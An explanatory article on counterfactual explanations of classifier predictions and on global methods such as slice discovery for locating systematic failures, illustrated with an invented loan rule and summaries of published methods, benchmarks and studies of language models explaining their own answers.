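# Local counterfactual explanations and global methods for finding a model's systematic failures

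## What a practitioner may want to know about a model's mistakes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It may sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse", or chest X-rays by whether they show a collapsed lung. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They fit the program to past examples whose classes they know, then apply it to new cases. Classifiers make mistakes, and the people who build, check or depend on them have reason to ask why.

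A local counterfactual explanation is a small change to one input that would change the model's prediction, such as the extra income that would have qualified a refused applicant for the loan. Global methods search a whole dataset for one change that alters many predictions, for corrections that repair many mistakes, or for groups of inputs on which the model often errs. A local explanation of one mistake does not show how many other inputs share the fault, so a reader may take an isolated error for a problem with the whole model.

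### A loan rule, its boundary and the true labels

An invented lender makes the terms concrete. Its model approves an application if

0.1 × income (in thousands) + years of credit history ≥ 8

and refuses it otherwise. Someone who earns 50,000 a year and has two years of credit history scores 5 + 2 = 7, so the model refuses. On 60,000 a year, or with three years of history, the same person would score 8 and get the loan.

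If we plot all possible applicants with income on one axis and credit history on the other, those who score exactly 8 lie on a straight line, which runs from an income of 80,000 with no history to no income with eight years of history. This line is the model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that receive different predictions. Most models in use have far more than two inputs and a boundary too complicated to draw, but any change that alters a prediction still has to move the input across it.

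The boundary shows what the model predicts, but checking whether a prediction is right requires the true label, which is the correct class of the input by some standard outside the model. An error is a prediction that differs from the true label. For the lender, the true label is whether the applicant would repay, so the model makes an error when it approves someone who defaults or refuses someone who would have repaid.

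A lender cannot tell from its records which refusals were mistakes, because the applicants it refused never had a loan to repay. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Nobody knows which of the other 5,780 applicants would have repaid, and they are not a random sample, because the bank refused those it thought most likely to default.

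*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives a small example, adapted here to loans, that shows how much missing labels can matter. Suppose a lender knows the outcome for a quarter of a population, and half of these known outcomes are repayments. A model that predicts "repay" for everyone and a model that predicts "default" for everyone are then each wrong on half of the known outcomes. If all the hidden outcomes are repayments, however, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the population and the second about 87.5%. If they are all defaults, the figures are reversed. More records of the same kind would not show which model is better; someone has to uncover hidden labels. A practitioner studying a model's mistakes should therefore ask early which inputs have known labels.

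### Isolated errors and systematic failure modes

A model that gets 950 out of 1,000 inputs right has an overall accuracy of 95%, whether or not its 50 errors have anything in common. The errors may be scattered among the inputs, or 30 of them may fall within one group of 50 similar inputs. In the second case, the error rate is 60% in that group and about 2% everywhere else.

In *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021) call errors from noise in the process itself "relatively benign" and consider systematic errors much more serious because they make a model inherently unreliable. Their toy example is a program that answers questions about pictures. It fails on "How many ducks are in the picture?" and a similar question about roosters, but correctly answers "Do you see ducks in the puddle?" The combination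 of "how" and "many" is associated with failure, while the word "ducks" is not, which suggests that the program has trouble counting. The program also fails on "What are the ducks eating?", but the pattern doesn't explain that error, which may be an isolated one.

A systematic failure mode is a describable kind of input on which the model errs much more often than elsewhere, for a shared reason. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, put the statistical part of this idea into a formula. Take all inputs with the same true label *y*, divide them by whether they have some attribute, and compare the error rates *e*:

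*e*(*y*, with the attribute) ≫ *e*(*y*, without the attribute)

The comparison stays within one true class because, otherwise, any attribute common in a class that is hard for the model with or without it would seem to cause errors. The sign ≫ means "much greater than", but the definition doesn't specify how much greater. Liu and colleagues required an accuracy gap of at least 10% in the failures they simulated.

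The formula does not identify a shared reason for the errors, and a high error rate does not guarantee that there is one. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *CB-SLICE* that some of the error-prone groups an algorithm finds reflect noise. When there is a shared reason, it is often one of the three that Liu and colleagues simulate. The training data may contain a spurious correlation (an association that the model uses although it does not hold in general), too few examples of the group, or examples with wrong labels.

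In the loan example, some applicants might be recent arrivals to the country who earn 70,000 and have no local credit history. They score 7, and the model refuses them all. If most of them would repay, the lender has a systematic failure mode: the group is easy to describe, and most of the refusals in it are wrong because the rule treats an absent history like a bad one. The lender could not discover this from its own records.

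*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) tested eight pretrained image models on 4,758 X-rays for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, which is visible on the image. About 74% of the images with a pneumothorax showed a tube, against 11% of those without. The six medical models looked good overall, ranking an image with a pneumothorax above one without it 88% to 96% of the time. The researchers then compared small pneumothoraces with and without a tube and found that the models were using the tube as a shortcut. The models had partly learned to detect the treatment, which is of little help in diagnosing patients who have not yet been treated.

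### Scope: one input, a subgroup or the whole dataset

The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs it covers. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Perspectives*, use one notation for the usual scopes. An input is a list of numbers *x*, and a change is a list *d* of amounts to add to it, so the changed input, called the counterfactual, is *x*′ = *x* + *d*.

- A **local** counterfactual explanation has its own *d* for each input.
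- A **group-wise** counterfactual explanation has one *d* for all members of a subgroup.
- A **global** counterfactual explanation has one *d* for the whole dataset or, more loosely, one rule or direction of change for many inputs.

"Earn 10,000 more" is a correct local explanation for the applicant who scores 7, but a poor global one. It works for refused applicants who score 7 or more, but not for those who score 5, who would need to earn 30,000 more.

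Research has concentrated on local counterfactuals. Of the 14 widely used methods benchmarked in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), ten are local, two are global and two are group-wise. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that the vast majority of existing work is local and that the theoretical trade-offs between local and global counterfactuals remain poorly understood.

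Scope also applies to methods that never alter an input. Slice discovery, for instance, searches a whole dataset, but each finding concerns a single slice with unusually many errors. A slice is a subset whose members share a describable attribute.

### Target: unfavourable predictions or wrong ones

Methods also differ in which predictions they are designed to change, though discussions of scope tend to omit this difference. A flip is any change of prediction, whether or not the first prediction was wrong. A correction is a flip from a wrong prediction to the true label. Most counterfactual methods look for flips. In the *CEL* benchmark, for example, the experimenters choose a desired class for each dataset and explain the test inputs that the model places in another class, regardless of their true labels.

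Take 100 applicants, and suppose for once that the lender knows how each would behave:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 54 | 6 |
| Model refuses | 10 | 30 |

A method that targets unfavourable predictions covers all 40 refusals, while one that targets errors covers 16 cases, the ten people wrongly refused and the six wrongly approved. Only the ten wrongful refusals belong to both sets. A change that flipped all 40 refusals to approvals would count as a complete success for the first method, even though 30 of those refusals were correct and the method does not cover the six wrongful approvals.

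If a refused applicant really does earn 10,000 more next year, the chance of repayment may rise as well, and the old true label may no longer apply. A changed prediction alone doesn't show whether the true label has changed too. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), one of the earliest accounts of the method, states that counterfactual statements describe only what the decision-maker believes, "which need not reflect reality". Correction methods need changes that leave the true label the same. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) gives the example of a zebra photograph that a model labelled an African hunting dog. More "stripes" in the model's internal representation would correct the prediction, and the true label would still be zebra. The paper's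 stated aim is to understand the model's limitations and biases, and changing the prediction is a means to that.

Scope and target are independent of each other, so the families of methods fall into a table of six cells.

| Scope | Unfavourable predictions (flip) | Wrong predictions (correct or locate) |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Local counterfactual explanations, including advice to a refused applicant | Counterfactuals of a single error, aimed at its true label |
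| Subgroup | Group-wise counterfactual explanations | Slice discovery; a correction of one error tried on others of the same type |
| Whole dataset | Global counterfactual explanations | Corrections learned from many errors at once; patterns that separate wrong predictions from right ones |

The left-hand column requires only the model and some inputs. Everything in the right-hand column also requires true labels, and slice discovery and pattern mining only locate the errors. Work in the right-hand column often starts with one error and then extends to others like it. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) alters misclassified photographs until an image classifier gives the true class, and finds that the classifier tends to mistake painted wooden spoons for maracas. *UniCoMTE* (Li, Sencan and colleagues, 2025) changes one misclassified heartbeat recording so that the model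 classifies it correctly, then applies the same change to other recordings that the model misclassified in the same way.

### The applicant, the developer and the auditor

A refused applicant asks about one decision. Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation could do for the applicant: help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better result next time. The last is called recourse, and it requires finding a change that would flip the decision. To contest the decision, the applicant has to argue that it was wrong. "With an income of 60,000 you would have been approved" helps with that if the applicant does earn 60,000 and the lender has the wrong figure.

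European law now gives some support to people who want a decision explained. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about a mobile operator that refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used their data, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

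A developer who looks at the same refusal wants to know what to repair. Abid and colleagues say that developers typically ask whether the training data contained too few similar cases, whether something went wrong when the input was prepared, or whether the model has learned a spurious correlation. The repair depends on the answer. In one of their scenarios, a pathologist downloads a model with a high reported accuracy and finds that it does poorly on his own slides, because their hues differ from those in the training data. Adjusting the colours fixes the problem, but a model that relies on a more complex spurious correlation might need retraining. Correcting one error can suggest a reason for it, but the developer also has to know how many errors share that reason before deciding whether the repair is worth making.

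An auditor checks from outside whether the model treats some groups worse than others, often without access to its internals or training data. One form of worse treatment is what *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) calls recourse bias, where one subgroup would have to change more than another to obtain a good decision. If the lender's refused applicants from one district mostly score 7 and those from another mostly score 5, applicants from the second district need three times the rise in income, even if both districts have the same refusal rate. A local explanation for one applicant cannot reveal this bias and, as Ley and colleagues point out, may even suggest that a biased model is fair.

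The other meaning concerns errors, and it is hard for an auditor to know which groups to compare. Auditors commonly divide the data by recorded attributes such as age or sex. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) compared this practice with using groups found by an algorithm. On chest X-rays, the algorithm consistently found subgroups on which the model's accuracy was below 60%, while accuracy on most subgroups was near 90%. None of the groups based on recorded attributes had accuracy that low. Among images of skin lesions, the algorithm found a subgroup of 738 on which the model was right 5% of the time. The discovered groups matched visual features of the images rather than patient demographics, so an audit by age and sex alone would have missed them.

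## How to explain one prediction by a small change

An applicant who earns 55,000 a year and has one year of credit history scores 5.5 + 1 = 6.5 under the loan rule, so the lender refuses. A local counterfactual explanation of this refusal is the smallest change that would bring the score to 8. The steps are the same for an applicant who wants the loan and for a developer who suspects a mistake:

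1. Record the input, the model's prediction and, if anyone knows it, the true label.
2. Choose the target prediction: the favourable class for the applicant, the true label for the developer.
3. Decide which features (the separate facts in an input, such as income) may change, and how far.
4. Choose a distance, which puts a number on the size of a change.
5. Search for the nearest input that receives the target prediction.
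6. Put the changed features back one at a time, and keep only the changes that the flip needs.
7. Round the result to values that can occur, run the model on it and confirm the flip.

The simplest search changes one feature at a time. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) moves each feature in regular steps and queries the model after each step until the prediction flips. For our applicant, the search would stop at an income of 70,000 or at 2.5 years of history. This search works with any model that accepts queries, but it misses combinations such as 5,000 more income and one more year of history, which also reach 8. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features, so most methods use an optimiser instead of trying them all.

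### The objective and its distance

Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ:  λ · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + dist(*x*, *x*′)

*f*(*x*′) is the model's numerical output for the changed input, such as a score or a probability, and *y*′ is the target output. The first term is large when the output is far from the target. The second measures the size of the change, and λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The optimiser in this search adjusts the input and keeps the model's internal weights fixed, whereas in training it adjusts the weights to fit the examples.

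For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

dist(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how widely a feature varies. Suppose five applicants earn 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90 thousand. The median is 50, the differences from it are 20, 10, 0, 20 and 40, and the median of those differences is 20, so the MAD is 20. If the top earner made 900 thousand instead of 90, the MAD would still be 20, but the standard deviation would be more than fifteen times as large. If more than half of the applicants share the same value, the MAD is zero, and the practitioner has to choose another scale for that feature.

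Our applicant needs either 15,000 more income or 1.5 more years of credit history. If the income MAD is 20,000, the income change has a distance of 15,000/20,000 = 0.75. With a history MAD of 3 years, the history change has a distance of 1.5/3 = 0.5, so it is nearer. With a history MAD of 1 year, its distance is 1.5, so the income change is nearer. Only the spread of credit histories among the other applicants differs between the two cases. "The smallest change" therefore means little unless the explanation also states the distance measure and the data used to calculate it.

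The form of the distance also matters. Because the formula adds up absolute differences, the nearest point across a straight boundary usually differs in only one feature. If we square the differences instead, with MADs of 20 and 3, the nearest approval has about 4,600 more income and just over one more year of history. Wachter and colleagues chose absolute differences partly because people find a change to one or two features easier to understand.

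"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" compares distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. The goal is to find the smallest change to a student's inputs that would make the prediction exactly average. With squared, unscaled differences, the counterfactuals included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, because the grade scale is short and even large relative changes add little to the distance. Dividing by the standard deviation brought the grade averages back into a normal range. With absolute differences divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the grade averages did not change, and the first student's counterfactual was an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

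Race needed separate treatment because the data record it as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the optimiser returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The researchers ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer counterfactual. For both Black students in the example, the closest counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race.

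The loan rule shows what λ does. Let *f* be the loan score, the target 8 and the history MAD 3. At λ = 0.1, the best solution is to change nothing, because any move would add more penalty for distance than it would remove for missing the target. At λ = 1, the solution adds 1.33 years of history, which raises the score to 7.83, still a refusal. The score reaches 7.98 at λ = 10 and 7.998 at λ = 100. Wachter and colleagues raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. But a score of 7.998 is still a refusal, so it is safer to aim slightly past the boundary or round the change up.

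If the decision boundary is curved, the optimiser may also stop at a change that is smaller than similar changes but not the smallest overall. Wachter and colleagues run the optimiser from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### Several different answers with DiCE

A single counterfactual may be of no use to the person who receives it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for a set of *k* counterfactuals *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ together. It minimises

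(1/*k*) Σ loss(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*′) + (λ₁/*k*) Σ dist(*c*ᵢ, *x*) − λ₂ · det(**K**)

The first two terms serve the same purpose as in the earlier objective, averaged over the set. The third rewards diversity. **K** is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual, and its entry for a pair is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(**K**), is near 0 if any two counterfactuals are almost the same, and near 1 if all of them are far apart.

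For two counterfactuals at distance *D*, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *D*)². In the loan example, "15,000 more income" and "1.5 more years" differ by 0.75 on income and 0.5 on history. DiCE averages these differences instead of adding them, so *D* = 0.625 and the determinant is 0.62. For "1.5 more years" and "1.6 more years", the determinant is only 0.03.

DiCE also changes the prediction term. If the output is a probability and the target is 1, a squared difference keeps pushing the input away from the decision boundary long after the prediction has flipped. DiCE instead uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the predicted probability of the target class reaches about 73%. Categorical features, such as occupation, have no natural scale, so DiCE counts any change of category as a distance of 1. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how hard a change is to make, since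 getting a new degree is harder than most other changes of category.

DiCE was tested on 500 inputs from each of four datasets about income, credit and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid, meaning that they flipped the prediction to the target, even when it generated ten per input. Random restarts did much worse on the bail data, where most of the ten were duplicates or failed to flip the prediction. Because DiCE also aims for diversity, its counterfactuals lay further from the original input than those of methods that aimed only for closeness. An applicant can choose the easiest of several changes, but a developer still has to work out which of them, if any, reveals a fault in the model.

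### Sparse, plausible and actionable changes

A nearby input may still make a poor explanation, and later methods add three kinds of constraint.

**Sparsity** means changing few features. To achieve it, DiCE resets the numerical features that changed only a little after the search is done, one at a time, for as long as the prediction stays flipped.

**Plausibility** means that the changed input resembles real data. An optimiser that treats every feature as independent may produce a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Some methods therefore estimate how common combinations of values are in the data and keep the search to the common ones. A simpler precaution, which Wachter and colleagues used on medical data, is to keep each feature within the range seen in training.

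**Actionability** means that the person could make the change. DiCE lets users set a range for each feature or choose which features may vary. In one example without such limits, the model predicted that an unmarried 22-year-old woman would earn at most $50,000, and one of DiCE's counterfactuals changed her to a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree.

Ranges alone do not capture how features affect each other. A person cannot earn a degree and become younger, and our applicant cannot gain 1.5 years of credit history without waiting 1.5 years. Mothilal and colleagues filter out counterfactuals that break known causal rules like these. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out, arguing that accurate ones are very hard to build and that some uses do not need them. For example, an applicant checking the lender's records for mistakes does not need one, because one field can be wrong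 without another being wrong.

Actionability constraints can hide a model's faults from a developer. In the bail data, DiCE found that a defendant would have received bail if he had been white. He could not act on that, but it is evidence of possible racial bias in the model. A search that held race fixed would have missed it, so a developer looking for faults should also run the search with personal attributes free to change.

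### How local methods compare

Published comparisons of these methods used to be hard to trust because each study used its own data splits, models and measures. In the CEL benchmark, Furman and colleagues apply one procedure to 14 methods and 18 datasets. Thirteen datasets are for classification and five for regression, where the model predicts a number. They split each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn. For classification, they explained the predictions of a logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, and a small neural network, then averaged the results.

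Their main local comparison covers seven methods on seven classification datasets.

| Property | Measure | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Share of counterfactuals that receive the target prediction | Most methods reach 100% |
| Closeness | Distance from the original input | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE |
| Sparsity | Share of features changed | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX |
| Plausibility | Estimated density of real data around the counterfactual | PPCEF and CCHVAE |
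| Speed | Average running time | CCHVAE (11.7 seconds), then CADEX |

CADEX adapts a technique for fooling classifiers with small changes. It found the closest counterfactuals, but they were less plausible, and it often failed to flip the prediction on data that mixed numbers and categories. CCHVAE and PPCEF both use a second model that has learned what realistic inputs look like, and their counterfactuals had high validity and plausibility. CEGP, which steers the search towards a typical member of the target class, took 474.4 seconds on average. SACE, which works from existing cases, produced much more distant counterfactuals than the other methods.

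PPCEF's lead on plausibility warrants some caution. PPCEF searches with a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how probable an input is, and CEL scores plausibility with the same type of model. Two of CEL's authors also helped develop PPCEF.

This comparison leaves out Wachter's original method, although the benchmark's conclusion gives it a running time of under a second. The regression tests include it, and the task there was to raise the predicted number by 20% of its range. Wachter's method and its only competitor, CEARM, had similar average errors of about 0.1, but Wachter's method took 7.4 seconds and CEARM took 69.5.

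No method was best on every property, so the choice depends on the purpose. A close and sparse counterfactual is easy to read, which suits a first look at a suspected error. Plausibility matters more when advising an applicant, so PPCEF or CCHVAE is a better place to start.

### Images and text

Tiny changes to many of a photograph's thousands of pixels can flip a classifier's prediction without visibly changing the image. A search for the smallest pixel change therefore tends to find noise that doesn't help a person understand the prediction. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Looking in the Mirror* when they trained an image generator to keep its counterfactuals close to the original pixels.

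Many methods avoid the noise by using a generative model to produce a realistic image of the target class. The image may look convincing, but the generator has learned its own distinction between the classes, which may differ from the classifier's. Chowdhury and colleagues call this mismatch a failure of faithfulness.

Mirror-CFE works with the classifier's internal features, the list of numbers that its early layers compute from an image. The classifier's last layer separates the classes in this feature space with flat boundaries, like the straight line in the loan example. To turn a handwritten 4 into a 9, the method moves the image's features straight towards the boundary between the two classes and on to their mirror image on the other side. The classifier assigns 4 and 9 equal probability at the boundary, and the two original probabilities are swapped at the mirror image. Any point between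 the boundary and the mirror image is a counterfactual. A trained generator turns points along the path into pictures, so the user sees a gradual change from 4 to 9 instead of a single altered image. The user still has to run the classifier on each generated picture to confirm its prediction.

Text has no small steps between one word and the next, so the methods replace whole words or rewrite the sentence. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five methods on a classifier built from the language model BERT. HotFlip chooses the most effective replacements using the classifier's gradients, which show how sensitive its output is to each word. CLOSS does the same but picks only from words that are plausible in that position according to a language model. Polyjuice uses a language model trained to write counterfactuals,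 and two versions of FIZLE prompt GPT-4-Turbo for them.

On film reviews, CLOSS flipped the prediction in 96% of cases, the two FIZLE versions in 88% and 85%, HotFlip in 63% and Polyjuice in 35%. On a second task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, CLOSS reached 99%, while the FIZLE versions fell to 42% and 26%. Polyjuice and FIZLE generally wrote more natural sentences, but they lacked access to the classifier's gradients, which indicate which words affect its prediction. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4-Turbo, but step 7 is still necessary, even for a fluent edit, because only the classifier's output shows whether the prediction has flipped.

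### Asking a language model about its own answers

When the classifier is a language model, we can also ask it what would have changed its answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models in three steps. The model answers a question, rewrites the question so that the answer would be a given alternative, and then answers the rewritten version. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a parcel, then had to rewrite the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

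On such mathematics problems, most models hit the target less than 10% of the time. They did better at classifying text, but the results depended on whether the earlier conversation remained in the model's context during the third step. On the mathematics problems, keeping it there made many more counterfactuals appear valid. A fair test therefore gives the model the rewritten question in a new conversation.

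A valid counterfactual can still be uninformative if the change is much larger than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured this with three small prediction tasks on income, house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could query a model on all of them and find the smallest change that would alter each prediction.

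When asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave a valid one, but it made the smallest possible change in only 2.9% of cases. OpenAI's o3, for example, often explained what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million by giving the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little to alter the prediction, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%.

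Mayne and colleagues tested possible causes of these failures. Random variation in the answers did not explain them, because 91% of one model's invalid counterfactuals failed under all 50 rewordings of the income task. Arithmetic errors did not explain them either, since o3 made no mistakes in a separate test of comparing distances. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt to predict its own answer, but telling the model to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

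Evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and found that the share of successful flips rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had found that smaller models tended to do better, and Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link with general ability. The edits in the Kalyvas study stayed close to the original text, but nobody knows the smallest possible edit to a film review, so the study could not test for the larger-than-necessary edits that Mayne and colleagues found.

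The wording of the request also affects the explanations. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. But they flipped the prediction less often, so a reader who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less accurate ones.

Training may help with an easier task, where the model only has to predict the effect of an edit that someone else proposes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained a model to say how its answer would change if, for example, a hint were removed from the question. The correct responses were based on the model's behaviour before this training, but that behaviour shifted slightly during training. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new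 behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. This happened only if the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that training on the measured effects of many different edits also improved predictions about kinds of prompt absent from the training data.

Even an imperfect self-explanation can be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that self-explanations helped human participants predict a model's answers to changed questions, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers had changed the questions.

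Making the edit and running the model is usually more reliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model can do this by sending the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and reading the answer. Karvonen and colleagues automated the process with CHIVE, in which a second model looks for unexpected behaviour, proposes edits and measures their effects. Because a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, CHIVE collects 30 responses to a prompt and compares how often the behaviour occurs before and after the edit.

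In one case, Google's Gemma 3 gave the wrong range for a line of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Investigating a behaviour like this one takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2 in total.

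## What one explanation shows about other errors

Renaming two inputs of a function almost eliminated Gemma 3's mistake about the range of a random number, so the mistake depended on the names. The experiment used only one line of code, so it did not show how many of Gemma's other coding mistakes come from misleading names, or how often Gemma answers correctly despite such names. A developer who has explained one error needs to know both before changing the model.

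### What a valid counterfactual establishes

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, defines a counterfactual to an input *x* as a point *c* that solves

minimise *d*(*c*, *x*) subject to *f*(*c*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the model and *d* the distance. Any point that meets the condition proves that the prediction depends on at least one of the features that differ between *c* and *x*.

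A counterfactual that is close to the original input, but not the closest, can mislead. Freiesleben imagines two altered versions of a refused loan application, both of which the model approves. They differ only in gender, and the closer one keeps the applicant's original gender. Someone who saw only the other version would conclude that gender had affected the decision, although it had not. Changing the features back one at a time, as in step 6 of the procedure above, reveals when a changed feature made no difference.

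*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) makes this check part of its definition. Its method, SEDC, divides a photograph into segments and blanks them out until the classifier changes its answer. The blanked segments should be irreducible, meaning that no smaller subset of them would change the answer. On 100 photographs of cats, the explanation was irreducible in 96 cases and larger than necessary in two. The remaining two explanations had too many subsets to check in 15 seconds (one, with 23 segments, had more than eight million).

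Even an irreducible explanation holds only near its own input. Suppose the lender's model gave no credit for history beyond five years. Our applicant with an income of 55,000 and one year of history would still get the loan with 1.5 more years. Someone with an income of 25,000 and six years of history would score 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, and more history would not help. The first applicant's explanation does not reveal the cap.

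A model may also use a feature that doesn't appear in an explanation. In the law-school example from the previous section, changing a student's race counted as a large distance because only 6% of the students in the data were Black. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) points out that the model's racial bias was therefore detectable only in the counterfactuals for Black students. If the bias had been slightly weaker, changing the exam score might always have been the smaller change, and race might never have appeared. Searching for several different counterfactuals made the bias obvious.

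### Right and wrong refusals get the same explanation

Freiesleben's formula contains the model, the input and a distance, but not the true label. He calls counterfactuals "agnostic with respect to the true label" and illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that is never wrong. Given a handwritten 3, we can still find a valid counterfactual by searching for the most similar image that the classifier classifies as a 9.

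Two applicants might both earn 55,000 and have one year of credit history, though one would repay the loan and the other would default. Both score 6.5, and the lender refuses both. Because their inputs are identical, a counterfactual search with the same settings returns the same answer for each, perhaps "1.5 more years of history". That answer cannot be evidence that refusing the first applicant was a mistake, because the search gives the same answer for the second, who was rightly refused.

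Without true labels, we can't use standard counterfactuals to count a model's errors or find where they lie, however many we collect. The lender in the earlier table refused 40 applicants, ten of whom would have repaid. Suppose we compute a counterfactual for each refusal. If the applicants' outcomes were reversed, 30 refusals would be wrong instead of ten, but all 40 counterfactuals would be the same.

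Some explanations look suspicious even without the label. If a model stops detecting a collapsed lung when someone erases the chest tube from the X-ray, a doctor can see that something is wrong, but only by using medical knowledge that the explanation lacks. The doctor also can't tell from the explanation how often the model is wrong, since a model that looks for tubes will often be right.

Any rule that uses only income and credit history must give the two identical applicants the same prediction, so it will be wrong about one of them. To fix this, the developer would need another feature that distinguishes them, and a counterfactual based only on income and credit history cannot identify that feature.

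### When the true label is the target

With two classes, using the true label as the target doesn't change the explanation of an error. If the model refuses someone who would repay, an ordinary search would target "approve" anyway, because it is the only other class. The developer can still use the true labels to choose which refusals to explain.

With more than two classes, the correct label also affects the search. SEDC stops as soon as the predicted class changes. To explain errors, Vermeire and Martens use a variant called SEDC-T, which keeps blanking out segments until the classifier predicts the correct class. At each step it favours the segments whose removal most raises the correct class's score relative to that of the originally predicted class. The blanked-out segments show which parts of the image kept the classifier from the right answer.

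One test of SEDC-T used a pretrained image classifier with 1,001 classes. Among 29,275 photographs with 20 different labels, the five most common kinds of error for each label accounted for 2,121 misclassified images. SEDC-T found a correction for 1,831 of them (86%) within 15 seconds each. Some corrections suggest a cause of the error. When the classifier mistook a beacon for a missile, the correction removed clouds that looked like an exhaust plume. When it mistook a revolver for a pencil sharpener, the correction removed the cylinder.

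Many of the failures came from doubtful labels. The search failed on 36 of 57 photographs that were labelled "mouse" but classified as "desk". All 36 contained both a computer mouse and a desk, so "desk" was also a defensible answer. When the search cannot correct an error, it is therefore worth looking at the photograph before blaming the model.

An edit that corrects a model's prediction may still be a poor description of what went wrong. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to explain misclassified digits and doodles by editing them, then compared the edits with those of several algorithms. People made meaningful edits that were larger than necessary to correct the prediction and brought the image closer to a typical member of the correct class. A developer who wants to recognise the same fault elsewhere may need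 an edit that large, or one expressed in concepts such as stripes.

### Many explanations can be true at once

One input usually has many valid counterfactuals, and the algorithm, its settings and sometimes its random seed determine which ones a person sees. In an example from *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten counterfactual algorithms produced widely varying explanations for the same credit applicant.

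A decision can have several true counterfactual explanations, and whoever provides one can choose which to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a lender tells a refused woman that she would have got the loan with up to 10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender had stated a preference for explanations that change few features, which favours the second explanation, but it gave her the first to hide the role of gender. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the criterion that was supposed to select it.

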